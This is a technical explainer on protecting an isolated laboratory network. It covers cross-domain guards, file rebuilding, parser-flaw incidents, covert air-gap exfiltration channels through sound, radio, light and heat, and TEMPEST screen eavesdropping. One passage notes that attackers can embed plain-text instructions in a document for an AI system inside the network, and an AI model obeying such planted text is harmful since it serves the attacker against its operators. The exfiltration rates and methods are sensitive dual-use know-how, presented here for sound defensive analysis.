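A data diode does not check what it carries, so an owner who wants files checked needs a guard, a system between two networks that inspects each file or message and either passes or blocks it. Governments usually install guards as part of a cross-domain solution, which can also include diodes, malware scanners, login controls and logs. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a cross-domain solution should block everything by default and pass only data that meets rules set in advance.

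### One document crossing

Suppose the laboratory replaces its inbound discs with an inward diode and a guard, and a supplier sends a 20-page maintenance report with photographs and an embedded spreadsheet.

The guard first checks that this supplier is allowed to send files. Like a diode's sending proxy, it ends the incoming connection and keeps only the file. If the file is unusually large or arrives at an odd hour, the guard blocks it or alerts staff.

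Next the guard compares the file's type with a short list of permitted types. It extracts the spreadsheet and photographs and treats each as a separate file, repeating this until no file contains another. It has to decrypt encrypted files before it can inspect them. Then it scans every part for known malware, and may open the file on an isolated test computer to see what happens.

The guard then rebuilds the report, a process called content disarm and reconstruction. It takes the file apart, discards everything that the format's specification doesn't allow and makes a new file from the rest. It may also convert the report to another format, keeping the words and pictures but changing the underlying bytes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers this more effective than detection where possible. It can disable malware that no scanner recognises.

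Finally, the guard compares the new file with a schema, a formal description of what a file may contain, and sends it through the diode. If the report fails a check, staff should hold it until someone reviews it, as Australian rules require for manual imports (ISM Control's *ISM-1778* (2022)).

Sending the report back with an engineer's comments requires different checks, because secrets could now leak out. The guard reads the document's classification label and blocks its release to any network that isn't allowed to hold such material. It may also search for forbidden words, though that won't stop a thief who avoids them. A person who knows the subject then decides whether to release the document. People are poor at spotting hidden content, such as text beneath a picture, and they get worse as documents become longer or more frequent, so the guard should reveal anything hidden before the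 reviewer decides.

### Flaws in the inspection software

To inspect a report, the guard needs a parser, which is software that works out a file's structure from its bytes, including where a heading ends and a picture begins. Complex formats need long parsers, which are likely to contain mistakes. Bratus describes a common one in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, guidance from the US defence research agency DARPA. When a file understates the size of an item, the parser reserves too little memory, copies in the whole item and overwrites whatever was stored next to that space. An attacker may be able to use such a mistake to run code on the guard.

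In 2015 Google's Project Zero found a flaw of this general kind in appliances from the security company FireEye. The appliances extracted files from a copy of a network's traffic and examined them for malware. Ormandy (2015) reported in *FireEye Exploitation* that a malicious file could take complete control of the appliance through one of the examination tools. An attacker only had to send an email to someone on the network, and the recipient didn't have to open it. FireEye fixed the flaw within two days.

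From October 2022, a group that investigators linked to China sent emails whose attachments exploited a flaw in Barracuda's email gateway. The FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023) explains that the gateway's own scan of the attachment triggered the flaw. The gateway scanned every attachment, so the attack worked even if the recipient deleted the email unread. Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) report in *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* that many of the emails looked like ordinary spam, probably to discourage analysts from investigating them.

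Barracuda discovered the intrusions in May 2023, more than seven months after they began. About 5% of its active gateways showed signs of compromise, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Linked to Novel Chinese APT*, and almost a third of the affected organisations were government agencies. Within days of the company releasing patches, the attackers changed their malware to keep access. In August the FBI called the patches "ineffective" and told customers to remove all the gateways.

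In 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in an email gateway made by the Italian company Libraesva. The flaw was in a safety step that removes active code from files in compressed archives (Help Net Security's *Libraesva ESG zero-day vulnerability exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-59689)*). Libraesva confirmed one attack, on a single appliance, and attributed it to a hostile foreign state, according to ThaiCERT's *Nation-State Hackers Exploit Vulnerability in Libraesva Email Security Gateway* (2025).

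All three were commercial security products, and none was a guard approved for classified networks. These cases are good evidence that inspecting files exposes the inspecting software to attack, but they don't show how often guards fail. Government guards probably get more careful testing, though they have to parse the same document formats. AI tools are making parser flaws easier to find.

The owner can limit the damage from compromised inspection software by running it between two diodes that both point inwards, which engineers call a diode sandwich. The attackers who breached Barracuda's gateway could give it live commands because it was able to connect to their server. Inspection software inside the sandwich can't make such a connection, so the attacker has to send code that works without further commands, as with malware on a drive. The compromised software can still pass that code into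 the isolated network.

### Converting first and checking in hardware

In 2018 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a design for importing data that limits what an attacker can gain from a parser flaw. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from the vendor Glasswall, outlines the steps. Software first converts a complex file into a simple format, and a separate component verifies the result. The receiving computers are also set up not to run active code, such as the small programs in some documents.

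For example, the laboratory could turn each page of the report into a greyscale picture 1,000 pixels wide and 1,400 high, with one byte for the brightness of each pixel. A valid page is then exactly 1,400,000 bytes long. Any sequence of that length is a valid picture, even if it looks like static, so the verifier only has to count the bytes. The program that displays the page needs no parser for headings, embedded files or stated sizes.

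An attacker who takes over the converter can make it send a different picture, but the verifier will reject anything that isn't a picture of the right size. The converter can therefore be as complicated as the original format requires, as long as none of its output can bypass the verifier.

The verifier can be a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one task. It can check the data without running ordinary software, so a malicious file has no program to take over. Someone could still disable the check by reconfiguring the chip, so the owner should allow changes only in person.

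The main drawback is reduced usability. The laboratory's staff couldn't search the text of those page pictures, and the embedded spreadsheet would no longer calculate anything. The converter could send the text and figures in a slightly richer format, but the verifier would then need more rules. Glasswall, which sells a hybrid of software conversion and FPGA checks, acknowledges in *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* that relying on hardware alone can limit the processing of complex data.

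Price is another obstacle. Digital Catapult's *Configured Things enables secure cross-domain data exchange, using CHERIoT for configuration management* describes the hardware needed for the NCSC's approach as bespoke and too expensive for many businesses. The project it covers tried a cheaper approach, using chips that block many memory errors. These include the overwriting that Bratus describes, but the chips don't correct a rule that lets the wrong file through.

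The NCSC is replacing the 2018 design. In May 2026 it published guidance with six new design principles, and it will phase out the old import and export patterns as new ones become available, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) treats protection as something the whole data flow must provide, because a single appliance can't. It assumes attackers can find or buy unknown flaws and combine several of them. The NCSC still seems to support converting and checking files, since the new guidance describes a sequence of functions that builds confidence in the data as it moves.

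### Restricting what a format can express

Researchers in language-theoretic security want to prevent parser flaws by treating the set of valid files as a formal language, like the set of grammatical sentences in English. A program should check that the whole input belongs to the language before acting on any part of it, and the language should be simple enough to make that check reliable.

Bratus applies this approach in the guidance from DARPA's SafeDocs programme. Engineers write a machine-readable description of a format, down to the bits, including every relationship between its parts. For instance, if one field gives the length of another, the description states that the second field must have that length. A tool then generates the parser from the description, so no programmer can forget a check. A mistake in the description would still end up in the parser.

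The approach also addresses files that two programs interpret differently. Intersec (2018) describes a picture that can also be opened as a spreadsheet containing formulas. A guard might approve the picture, and a program on the protected network might then run the formulas. For some classes of language, no general procedure can decide whether two grammars describe the same set of inputs. Simple formats avoid this problem, and generating both parsers from one description makes disagreements much less likely.

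Bratus also rejects "input sanitization", in which software looks for known dangerous sequences and alters them. Attackers can get round it, and sometimes the alteration turns a harmless file into a harmful one. The Australian advice to rebuild files is consistent with this objection, because rebuilding makes a new file from fully checked contents, while sanitization patches suspicious bytes in the original. Vendors may use similar words for both, so a buyer should ask which method a product uses.

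### Raise the Bar and the evidence

The NSA sets the American standard through a programme called Raise the Bar, which has requirements for design, construction and installation. It applies to all cross-domain solutions that protect classified US government information and to those sold for export, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. Products also go through a laboratory assessment that takes months and includes attempts to break in, as Owl Cyber Defense's *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision* describes for one of the company's own products.

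The best public evidence that rebuilding files works comes from the NSA office that runs the programme. Tutin, writing for Glasswall, quotes the office as saying that government and commercial tests had shown the technique to be "highly effective" at stopping attacks. The office has access to tests that outsiders don't, so its opinion is some evidence. But the statement includes no failure rate, and a technique that stops thousands of existing malicious files might still fail against one written to get past a particular file-rebuilding product.

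The case for hardware checks is supported more by the argument about the converter than by field data. That argument is strong for a format like the page pictures, but it gets weaker with each feature that staff ask to keep.

Using several different filters helps less than you would expect from multiplying their miss rates. If two filters each miss one malicious file in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss one in 10,000. But an attacker with copies of both filters can keep changing a file until it passes both, and a more intelligent attacker would need fewer attempts.

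### Valid files that do harm

Even a perfect parser can only check that a file follows the rules of its format. Suppose the supplier's report gives a pump's pressure limit as 12 bar when the correct limit is 8. The page is a valid picture, and a rule that rejects impossible pressures would probably accept 12. An attacker who has broken into the supplier's computer could therefore cause damage without running any code in the laboratory, if an engineer trusts the report. The engineer should confirm a change like this with the supplier by phone and test it on a spare pump.

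If an AI system inside the network reads the report, the attacker can also write instructions to it in ordinary sentences, which the guard would pass like any other text. The UK's data protection regulator lists such embedded instructions among the threats from AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026).

Outgoing files can carry hidden data in the same way. Malware could store data in the last bit of each pixel's brightness, a change too small for a reviewer to see. Each page would then hide 1,400,000 bits, or 175,000 bytes. If the laboratory's five exports a month averaged 20 pages each, they could hide 17.5 megabytes a month. At that rate, smuggling out the whole terabyte would take almost 4,800 years, but one page could hide more than 5,000 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

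The guard could remove that hiding place by setting the last bit of every pixel to zero. But if a report has 256 places where either of two synonyms would do, the choice of words can encode the same key, and the reviewer would see a normal report. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data in complex files, and that a cross-domain solution can reduce how much data leaks but is unlikely to stop leaks entirely.

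### What the owner has to trust

With a data diode, the owner has to trust that the hardware has no return path and that nothing else connects the two networks.

The owner of a guard has to trust its parsers, its rules, the administrators who change the rules and the people who approve releases. Nobody can test a guard against every possible file. A flaw in a two-way guard may give an attacker control of traffic in both directions, and even a guard that works correctly reveals something about the protected network whenever it releases a file.

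Skill at finding flaws helps an attacker get past a guard, but it doesn't help them send data back through a diode, because the diode has no return path. Of the two, though, only the guard might stop malware travelling in the permitted direction.

### Choosing a link

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises owners to consider first whether they can avoid a new cross-domain solution by changing how they work. It also warns that one is likely to cost significantly more to run than other systems of similar size. Owners should make this choice separately for each flow of data.

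| What the work needs | Choice |
|---|---|
| People can carry the data quickly enough | no link |
| A steady one-way flow that can do no serious harm where it arrives and reveals nothing secret | diode |
| A steady one-way flow that could bring in malware or leak secrets | diode and guard in series |
| Live traffic both ways, and the owner could tolerate a breach | guard |
| Live traffic both ways, and the owner could not tolerate a breach | no link, and a change in how people work |

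A plant that sends temperature readings to an office fits the second row if the readings aren't secret. A secret network that receives hundreds of reports a day fits the third row, with the guard's filters between two inward diodes. Even with this setup, secrets should leave the network only by hand, because a guard can't reliably find a hidden key.

Live traffic, the fourth row, should be rare for an isolated network. If it is unavoidable, the owner should allow only short messages with fixed fields, and send the traffic in each direction through its own diode and filters. This makes it harder for a fault in one path to affect the other, though the link is still two-way.

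The laboratory's 30 imports and five exports a month fit the first row. Its staff can run the same conversion and format checks on the import computer before they burn each disc. This gives them much of the benefit of a guard without a permanent link.

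## Estimating what malware could leak through sound, radio, light and heat

Guards, diodes and discs control only the paths that the owner chose to provide. Malware inside the laboratory could instead turn a computer's own parts into a transmitter. To send data over such a covert channel, the malware generally varies something that a receiver can detect from outside the machine, such as the pitch of a fan or the radio noise from a cable, using one state for 1 and another for 0. The receiver records the changes and turns them back into data.

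The best-known work on these channels comes from Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. A survey by Guri cites the group's experiments with screen cables, USB connectors, hard-drive noise, the lights on switches and routers, and heat. Teams in China, Germany and South Korea have since built their own channels, so the principle doesn't depend on one laboratory's results.

Malware can leak data this way only if it is already running on the isolated computer, a receiver is within range, and nobody notices or interrupts the signal before the message ends. An attacker in another country can't place a receiver there in person, but may be able to use an employee's phone or watch. These devices have a microphone and an internet connection, so the attacker can break into one remotely and wait for its owner to carry it into the room.

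### The limit set by bandwidth and noise

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the highest rate at which any channel can carry data reliably:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available, in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power.

*RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) measured the radio signal from a computer's memory at several distances. The signal was 1,000 times as strong as the noise at 1 metre and about six times as strong at 7 metres. By Shannon's formula, each hertz of bandwidth could carry at most 10 bits a second at 1 metre and 2.9 at 7 metres. The bandwidth depends on how quickly the malware can change the signal. A fan takes seconds to change speed, while memory can go from busy to idle in less than a thousandth of a second.

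No attacker, however intelligent, can exceed this limit. But the owner doesn't know the limit for each part of each computer, and the published rates are only what researchers have managed so far. In Guri's tests, speeds of 5,000 bits a second and above mostly gave error rates of more than 5%, and he considered them less effective. If 5% of the bits are wrong at random, error correction can in theory still deliver about 71% of the raw rate, or 3,570 correct bits a second at a raw rate of 5,000. Another team had already reached 100,000 to 300,000 bits a second from a computer's memory, at distances under 3 metres. A more intelligent attacker would probably get closer to the limit than Guri or that team did.

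### Sound

The pitch of a fan's main tone rises with its speed. A seven-blade fan turning at 1,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) produces a tone of about 117 hertz (7 × 1,000 / 60). The malware described in *Fansmitter* (2016) sent data by switching a computer's fan between two speeds while a phone recorded the sound. Alternating between 4,000 and 4,250 rpm sent 15 bits a minute to a phone 1 metre away. At 8 metres the rate was 10 bits a minute.

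People can hear these tones, so *Fansmitter* suggests sending them when the room is empty. By then most people will have taken their phones home. A connected computer with a microphone could still pick up the tones, which is a good reason to keep such computers out of the room.

Ultrasound is faster and most adults can't hear it, but the computer needs a loudspeaker. In *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025), computers sent data to a smartwatch by playing 18.5 kilohertz for a 0 and 19.5 for a 1. The results were erratic. At 50 bits a second, a laptop's signal reached the watch without errors at 7 metres, failed completely at 8, and worked again at 9. With a passive loudspeaker, 5 bits a second failed at 9 metres but 50 worked. Echoes may explain some of this. Reception also depended on how the wearer held their wrist, because the body blocks ultrasound.

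The test messages were probably only about 24 bits long, because every error rate Guri reports, apart from the complete failures, is zero or roughly a multiple of 1/24. Even when all 24 bits arrive correctly, the true error rate could be as high as 12%, at the 95% confidence level. The experiment is good evidence that a watch can pick up such a signal, but the tests were too short to show precisely how reliably it does so.

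A computer's fans still make noise after its loudspeakers are removed, and its screen can make a faint sound too. *PIXHELL* (Guri, 2025) describes pixel patterns that make components inside an LCD screen vibrate at a chosen pitch.

### Radio

The cable to a screen carries each pixel's colour as a voltage, and rapid changes in voltage make the cable act as an antenna. In *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculated pixel patterns that make a cable send messages in the format of LoRa, a long-range radio system used by many cheap sensors. Ordinary LoRa receivers could read the messages. Malware can turn the monitor off while the cable keeps transmitting, so an employee would see only a dark screen.

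The fastest setting carried 21,600 bits a second over 10 metres, and with one type of cable it was almost as fast across a 40-metre office. A slower setting, nominally 1,160 bits a second, reached 87.5 metres outdoors. Although all the cables had metal shielding, the signal passed through a 30-centimetre concrete wall to a receiver 15 metres away.

At the channel's fastest setting, all messages of up to 360 bits arrived, but none of 400 bits did, because a message that long ran into the pause between two screen refreshes. Malware can avoid this by sending shorter messages.

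Sun and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use LoRa receivers that other people have already installed nearby. A distant attacker would then not need anyone to bring equipment. However, the team tested its own receivers, set to match the signal, so the results don't show that a stranger's receiver would pass the data on.

In Guri's RAMBO experiment, malware wrote to memory continuously for part of the time allotted to each bit and paused for the rest. The receiver was a software-defined radio, which can be programmed to tune to almost any frequency. At 1,000 bits a second, the signal arrived with 2–4% errors at 3 metres, and at 100 bits a second it arrived without errors at 7 metres. The malware also worked inside a virtual machine, although other programs using a lot of memory could interrupt it.

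### Light, heat and power

Malware can send data by blinking a computer's indicator lights to any camera or light sensor with a clear view of them. Guri's group made a hard drive's activity light send up to 4,000 bits a second, blinking too fast for anyone to see. An ordinary camera recording 60 frames a second would capture far fewer bits, so receiving data at the top speed requires a dedicated light sensor. Hard drive lights flicker in normal use, which helps hide the signal.

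Heat is much slower. In BitWhisper, a 2015 experiment, one computer ran heavy computations to warm another next to it, whose temperature sensors picked up the changes. The channel carried between 1 and 8 bits an hour.

Malware can also signal through the mains supply by varying the processor's workload. In *PowerHammer* (2018), the attacker clips a sensor around either the computer's power cable or the wiring in the building's electrical service panel. The panel is easier to reach without entering the secure room, but *BeatCoin* (2018) gives a rate of only 10 bits a second there. Either way, someone has to fit the sensor in person.

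*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, October 2026) demonstrates a channel that uses USB power controls. A program with administrator rights sent a message by repeatedly switching a USB device on and off. If a phone was charging from the computer, an app on the phone could read the message from changes in charging status. Otherwise, someone could read it by watching a device's light or behaviour.

Both phones they tested worked, at 0.2 to 0.25 bits a second, but reception from other devices often failed. On the Windows laptop, a mouse gave 1 bit a second, a webcam and a USB hub gave 0.25, and a keyboard and a headset's wireless adapter gave no usable signal. On the Ubuntu desktop, none of the five devices gave a usable signal. A radio picked up the switching too, but Choi and colleagues showed this only with the antenna touching the cable. The channel is also hard to hide from anyone at the computer,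 because the mouse stops working whenever the malware switches it off.

The table lists reported rates, some of which come from comparison tables in papers by Sun and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues. The conditions differ too much to rank the rates strictly.

| Signal | Rate | Range | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan noise | 10–15 bits a minute | 1–8 m | phone |
| Ultrasound | 5–50 bits a second | up to 9 m, erratically | infected smartwatch |
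| Screen cable, FM radio | 100–480 bits a second | 7–22 m | phone with an FM radio |
| Screen cable, LoRa | 21,600 bits a second | 10 m | matching LoRa receiver |
| Screen cable, LoRa | 1,160 bits a second | up to 87.5 m | matching LoRa receiver |
| Memory, RAMBO | 1,000 bits a second | 3 m | software-defined radio |
| Memory, fastest reported | 100,000–300,000 bits a second | under 3 m | software-defined radio |
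| Hard-drive light | up to 4,000 bits a second | clear view needed | light sensor |
| Heat | 1–8 bits an hour | 0.4 m | neighbouring computer |
| Mains current | 10 or 1,000 bits a second | service panel or computer's cable | clip-on sensor |
| USB power | 0.2–1 bit a second | attached phone, or clear view | phone or observer |

The fastest radio channels need equipment that employees don't normally carry. A distant attacker who has taken over a phone or watch can use only the slower channels, which carry up to a few hundred bits a second.

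### Signals going in

A few channels carry data into an isolated computer, and could give malware new orders without anyone bringing in a drive. They would partly defeat an outward diode, which a plant installs to keep commands out. *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025) lists several from earlier research. Infrared light flashed at a camera carried 100 bits per second over 130 metres. A laser aimed at an indicator light, which can also detect light, carried 18,200 bits per second over 25 metres. Both need a clear line of sight.

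Staat and colleagues also showed that a small device can receive radio signals without a radio receiver or any other sensor. The copper tracks on its circuit board pick up the waves, and a converter that normally measures voltages records the effect. A 20-watt transmitter sent 1,000 bits a second to a development board 3 metres away without errors. At 20 metres, 6.2% of the bits were wrong, few enough that error correction could repair them.

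All 14 devices they examined, including eight cryptocurrency hardware wallets, responded to radio. They tested bare circuit boards and decoded the signals on another computer. Their higher figure of 100,000 bits a second comes from a separate test, in which the pattern of bits was still visible in the signal but the device received no message. A metal enclosure stopped reception. The results are most relevant to owners of industrial controllers and similar equipment, and don't show that a desktop computer could receive in the same way.

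These signals can't normally infect a clean computer. A camera can record the flashes of an infrared light, but they have no further effect unless a program decodes them as commands and carries them out. Similarly, someone has to program a circuit board's converter to pick up a signal. The attacker therefore has to install the receiving program by some other route first.

Some devices are designed to respond to outside signals. The DolphinAttack experiment used ultrasound, which people can't hear, to give commands to voice assistants such as Siri. An owner who puts a voice-controlled device on an isolated network gives attackers a receiver they would otherwise have to install.

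### How long a leak would take

The time needed is the number of bits divided by the rate. At 1,000 bits a second, the laboratory's terabyte would take 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years. At 10 bits a second, a 4,096-bit encryption key would take 410 seconds, or about 7 minutes. The figures in the table are for continuous transmission without errors.

| Data | 0.25 bits a second | 10 bits a second | 1,000 bits a second | 300,000 bits a second |
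|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 17 minutes | 26 seconds | 0.3 seconds | under 0.001 seconds |
| 4,096-bit key | 4.6 hours | 7 minutes | 4 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Short document, 40,000 bits | 1.9 days | 67 minutes | 40 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte | 1,000 years | 25 years | 93 days | 7.4 hours |
| 1 terabyte | 1 million years | 25,000 years | 250 years | 10 months |

At the LoRa channel's top speed of 21,600 bits a second, leaking a terabyte would take about 12 years. Even the fastest reported channel would take 10 months, with a radio less than 3 metres away. Large archives are therefore fairly safe from this kind of theft, but keys, passwords and short documents are not.

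Malware that could select or summarize the important information in files would need to send much less, so an attacker could get much more value from a slow channel. For example, a 200-word summary of a project is about 1,200 characters, which good compression can reduce to roughly 2,400 bits. Sending that at 10 bits a second takes four minutes.

The main advantage of these channels over drives is speed, since a thief would get an answer in seconds instead of waiting for the next drive. A channel running all month at 1,000 bits a second would carry about 324 megabytes, less than the 500 megabytes the thief could hide on the laboratory's five outbound drives. If the laboratory has replaced those drives with discs of page images, on which the thief could hide only 17.5 megabytes a month, the channel would carry more than 18 times as much as the discs.

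A short secret also has to be useful outside the isolated computer. A login password is of little use to someone who can't reach the login screen, but a key that signs software, controls cryptocurrency or decrypts files the attacker has already copied from a supplier is valuable anywhere. The owner should keep such keys in a hardware security module, a device that uses a key without revealing it to the computer. Malware could still use the module to sign something, but couldn't send out the key.

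### How realistic the threat is

The laboratory results overstate how easily a real attacker could leak data, because the researchers controlled both the computer and the receiver, placed the receiver where it worked and knew when a message was coming. A real attacker would have to infect the isolated computer and then get a receiver into range at the right time. If the receiver is an employee's watch, the attacker has to infect that too, and the employee has to sit near the right machine with the wrist at a suitable angle.

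There is also no confirmed case of malware using one of these channels in a real attack. None of the 17 frameworks that ESET compared did so. In 2013 the security researcher Dragos Ruiu reported that malware he named BadBIOS seemed to pass data between laptops by ultrasound, but nobody else has confirmed it.

Attackers probably haven't needed these channels, because drives kept going in and out. Spies who could get someone into the building could also implant a radio, which doesn't depend on faint accidental signals. The difficulty of noticing such an attack only partly explains the lack of known cases. A burst of radio noise leaves no record in a network log, and few owners monitor for one, but analysts who have a copy of the malware can find the transmitting code even if nobody detected the signal. They have taken many such programs apart.

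The danger of such leaks may grow as the owner improves other controls, because a thief who can no longer use drives has more reason to try sound or radio. If staff still carry ordinary drives home, money spent on blocking ultrasound is probably wasted.

### What the owner can check

Banning phones, watches, earphones and other personal electronics from the room is the most useful measure against a distant attacker, because it removes receivers the attacker could use. The laboratory could put lockers outside the door for staff and visitors. The ban has to cover charging, since a phone plugged into an isolated computer is a receiver for Choi and colleagues' channel and also exposes the network to a USB device. People forget or ignore such rules, so somebody should check for devices at the door.

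Next, staff should look for equipment already in the building that could act as a receiver. A computer on the next desk could pick up sound or heat, and a security camera could film indicator lights or receive infrared signals. The laboratory should move connected computers out of the room and take cameras off any network that reaches the internet. It should also cover indicator lights visible from a window.

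Removing loudspeakers and microphones is cheap and stops ordinary ultrasonic communication in both directions. Disabling them in software protects less, as with USB ports. Quieter fans make a fan signal harder to receive but don't eliminate it.

Signals that travel through the air weaken with distance, but the distance needed for protection varies widely. Keeping radios 10 metres away would put them beyond the range of the RAMBO tests, but would do little against a screen cable whose signal reached 87.5 metres. Few owners control the land that far from their computers. The laboratory could put the computers that hold the most valuable keys in the middle of the building, and shield them if the remaining risk justifies the cost. Some magnetic signals pass through metal enclosures, so the phone ban should still apply.

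Jamming hides a signal under deliberate noise. Defenders can jam ultrasound, although the noise may disturb medical or industrial sensors. Radio jamming is usually a poor choice because it would also block other people's communications, which is illegal in many countries, and Sun and colleagues point out that malware could move to another frequency. A program that uses memory at random could drown out RAMBO's signal, but it slows the computer, and malware with administrator rights could stop it.

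Monitoring can raise false alarms or miss real leaks. Guri tried to detect suspicious memory use and got many false alarms, because hundreds of ordinary processes constantly use memory. A radio monitor might mistake a LoRa message from a screen cable for one from a neighbour's sensor. Staff can more easily investigate changes that have few innocent causes, such as a USB device that disconnects hundreds of times in an hour or a fan that keeps changing speed while the computer is idle.

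## Shielding and zoning equipment against leaking signals

The covert channels described so far need malware to turn part of a computer into a transmitter, but computers also leak signals in normal use. A screen cable radiates a faint version of the picture it carries, so someone nearby with an antenna may be able to read the screen of an uninfected computer. The laboratory's controls on drives, contractors and updates do not prevent this. Protection against these leaks is called emission security, which governments also call TEMPEST.

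Unless malware is transmitting selected data, a listener gets only what the equipment is processing at the time, such as the page on a screen. The laboratory's stored files would not leak this way unless staff opened them.

### From cipher machines to television sets

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teleprinter messages with a Bell Telephone device, the 131-B2 mixer. According to NSA's *TEMPEST*, an internal history declassified in 2007, a Bell researcher noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the mixer advanced a step. The spikes revealed the unencrypted text of the message.

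The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit leaking signals outside a laboratory. Bell's engineers therefore set up in a New York building about 80 feet (24 metres) from an Army cipher centre and recorded its signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75% of the text.

Bell then built a quieter mixer, but the Signal Corps rejected it because its enclosure made it hard to cool and repair. Commanders instead had to control an area about 100 feet across around each centre. The engineers' listening post would have been outside that 50-foot radius. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered the leak and read messages a quarter of a mile along the signal line. A later rule required 200 feet of controlled space in every direction. The history calls that figure "quite arbitrary" because it was the largest zone that most stations could maintain.

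The danger became widely known in 1985, when van Eck's *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* showed that an ordinary television could pick up the text on a computer screen about 50 metres away, or about 10 metres if the screen had a metal case. Van Eck estimated that better antennas and frequencies would extend these ranges to 1 kilometre and 200 metres respectively. The parts needed to steady the picture cost about 15 dollars. All the screens complied with the proposed limits on radio interference, so meeting such limits does not prevent eavesdropping.

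Those screens used high-voltage picture tubes, but flat screens leak too. Kuhn's *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* shows readable text received from a laptop 10 metres away, through three plasterboard walls.

### Reading screens with a neural network

HDMI, a common type of screen cable, sends each colour along a pair of wires with opposite voltages. Their radio emissions would cancel out if the two signals matched perfectly, but one lags slightly behind the other, so some emissions remain. These are strongest near multiples of the pixel rate. A screen showing 1,920 × 1,080 pixels receives 2,200 × 1,125, including blank margins, 60 times a second. That is 148.5 million pixels a second, so a listener would try 148.5 megahertz, 297 megahertz and so on.

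In *Deep-TEMPEST*, Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to reconstruct screen images from these emissions. Their radio receiver sampled the signal too slowly to separate the bits, so the network estimated which picture was most likely to have produced the signal, based on what it had learned about how web pages and documents usually look. The table shows its results on real recordings.

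| Method | Characters wrong |
|---|---|
| Earlier software without a neural network | 92.2% |
| Network trained only on simulated signals | 49.4% |
| Network trained on real recordings, using signal strength only | 43.6% |
| Network trained on real recordings, using the full signal | 35.3% |
| Network trained on simulated signals, then real recordings | 29.8% |

The equipment was the same in every case, so better inference alone raised the share of correct characters from about 8% to 70%. This is good evidence that a more intelligent listener could get more from the same leak. A text-recognition program counted the errors, and the improvement may be smaller for a human reader, who might have made out more of the earlier software's blurred pictures. The antenna was close to the cable, so the experiment doesn't show that better inference extends the range. Fernández and colleagues cite an earlier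 experiment in which researchers had already read a high-definition screen from 80 metres.

The network did worse on screens unlike those in its training. In one example at a different resolution, it got 50% of the characters wrong. Unfamiliar fonts raised the error rate to 48.7% in simulations, but a little more training brought it back to 29.8%. An eavesdropper could train the network in advance for each likely screen, since one common version of HDMI allows only 64 combinations of resolution and timing.

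Public information can narrow the choice further. Teodoro, Vieira and Queiroz (2026), in *Pre-Characterization of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Leakage Using Publicly Available Information*, used it to predict where a voting machine's display would leak. *Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter–Ballot Linking* (2026) adds that a listener who can estimate the pixel rate has far fewer frequencies to search. This gives the laboratory another reason to leave model numbers out of its tenders.

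Fernández and colleagues found that faint noise added to the picture, or a background that gradually changes shade, made the text unreadable to their network. Both measures are inexpensive, but neither is reliable, because a listener could train a new network on pictures that include them.

### Decibels, distance and zones

Engineers measure how much a signal weakens in decibels (dB):

loss in dB = 20 log₁₀(field strength before / field strength after)

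A loss of 20 dB therefore means a tenfold drop in field strength, 60 dB a thousandfold drop, and 100 dB a 100,000-fold drop. Losses in decibels add up, so a wall that removes 7 dB and a distance that removes 20 dB together remove 27 dB.

In open space, a radio signal's field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so each tenfold increase in distance weakens the signal by 20 dB. Ordinary walls add little attenuation. Kuhn cites 7 dB for 20 centimetres of concrete block, slightly more than the loss from doubling the distance, and advises counting on only 5 dB from a building.

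NATO defines three levels of protected equipment according to how close an attacker could get. Its emission limits are secret. The last column of the table shows how much stronger emissions could be at each level, calculated so that an attacker in open space would receive the same signal.

| Level | Assumed distance to attacker | Extra emission that distance allows |
|---|---|---|
| A | about 1 m | none |
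| B | about 20 m | 26 dB (20 times the field strength) |
| C | about 100 m | 40 dB (100 times the field strength) |

Choosing equipment by distance in this way is called zoning. *Availability of shielded devices*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI), gives the German rules. A computer for secret data needs Level A protection in a zone of up to 20 metres, and progressively less in zones of up to 100 metres, up to 1,000 metres and beyond 1,000 metres. Many unmodified computers meet the requirements for the outermost zone, but every individual device must still pass a test.

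Zoning costs little if the owner already controls the land. It doesn't stop signals that travel along wires, as the CIA showed by reading the signal line.

### Quieter equipment, shielded rooms and separate wiring

Manufacturers can reduce the signals that equipment leaks by shortening its internal wires, running each return wire beside its signal wire, and choosing components that switch no faster than necessary. Metal cases and cable filters reduce the leakage further.

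Running many machines together to hide each one's signal is less reliable. American stations that couldn't control 200 feet of space could instead run at least ten teleprinters at once. But van Eck found that even two screens of the same model radiate most strongly at different frequencies, so a listener can pick one out of a group.

A shielded room is a metal enclosure in which the owner can use ordinary equipment. Kuhn calculated how much shielding such a room needs by adding up what helps and hinders a listener. He assumed a listener 30 metres away at a quiet site, with an antenna array small enough to hide behind a window. The array adds 16 dB, and averaging 32 repeats of the screen picture adds 15 dB. Distance, walls, background noise and the receiver's own noise make the signal harder to pick up.

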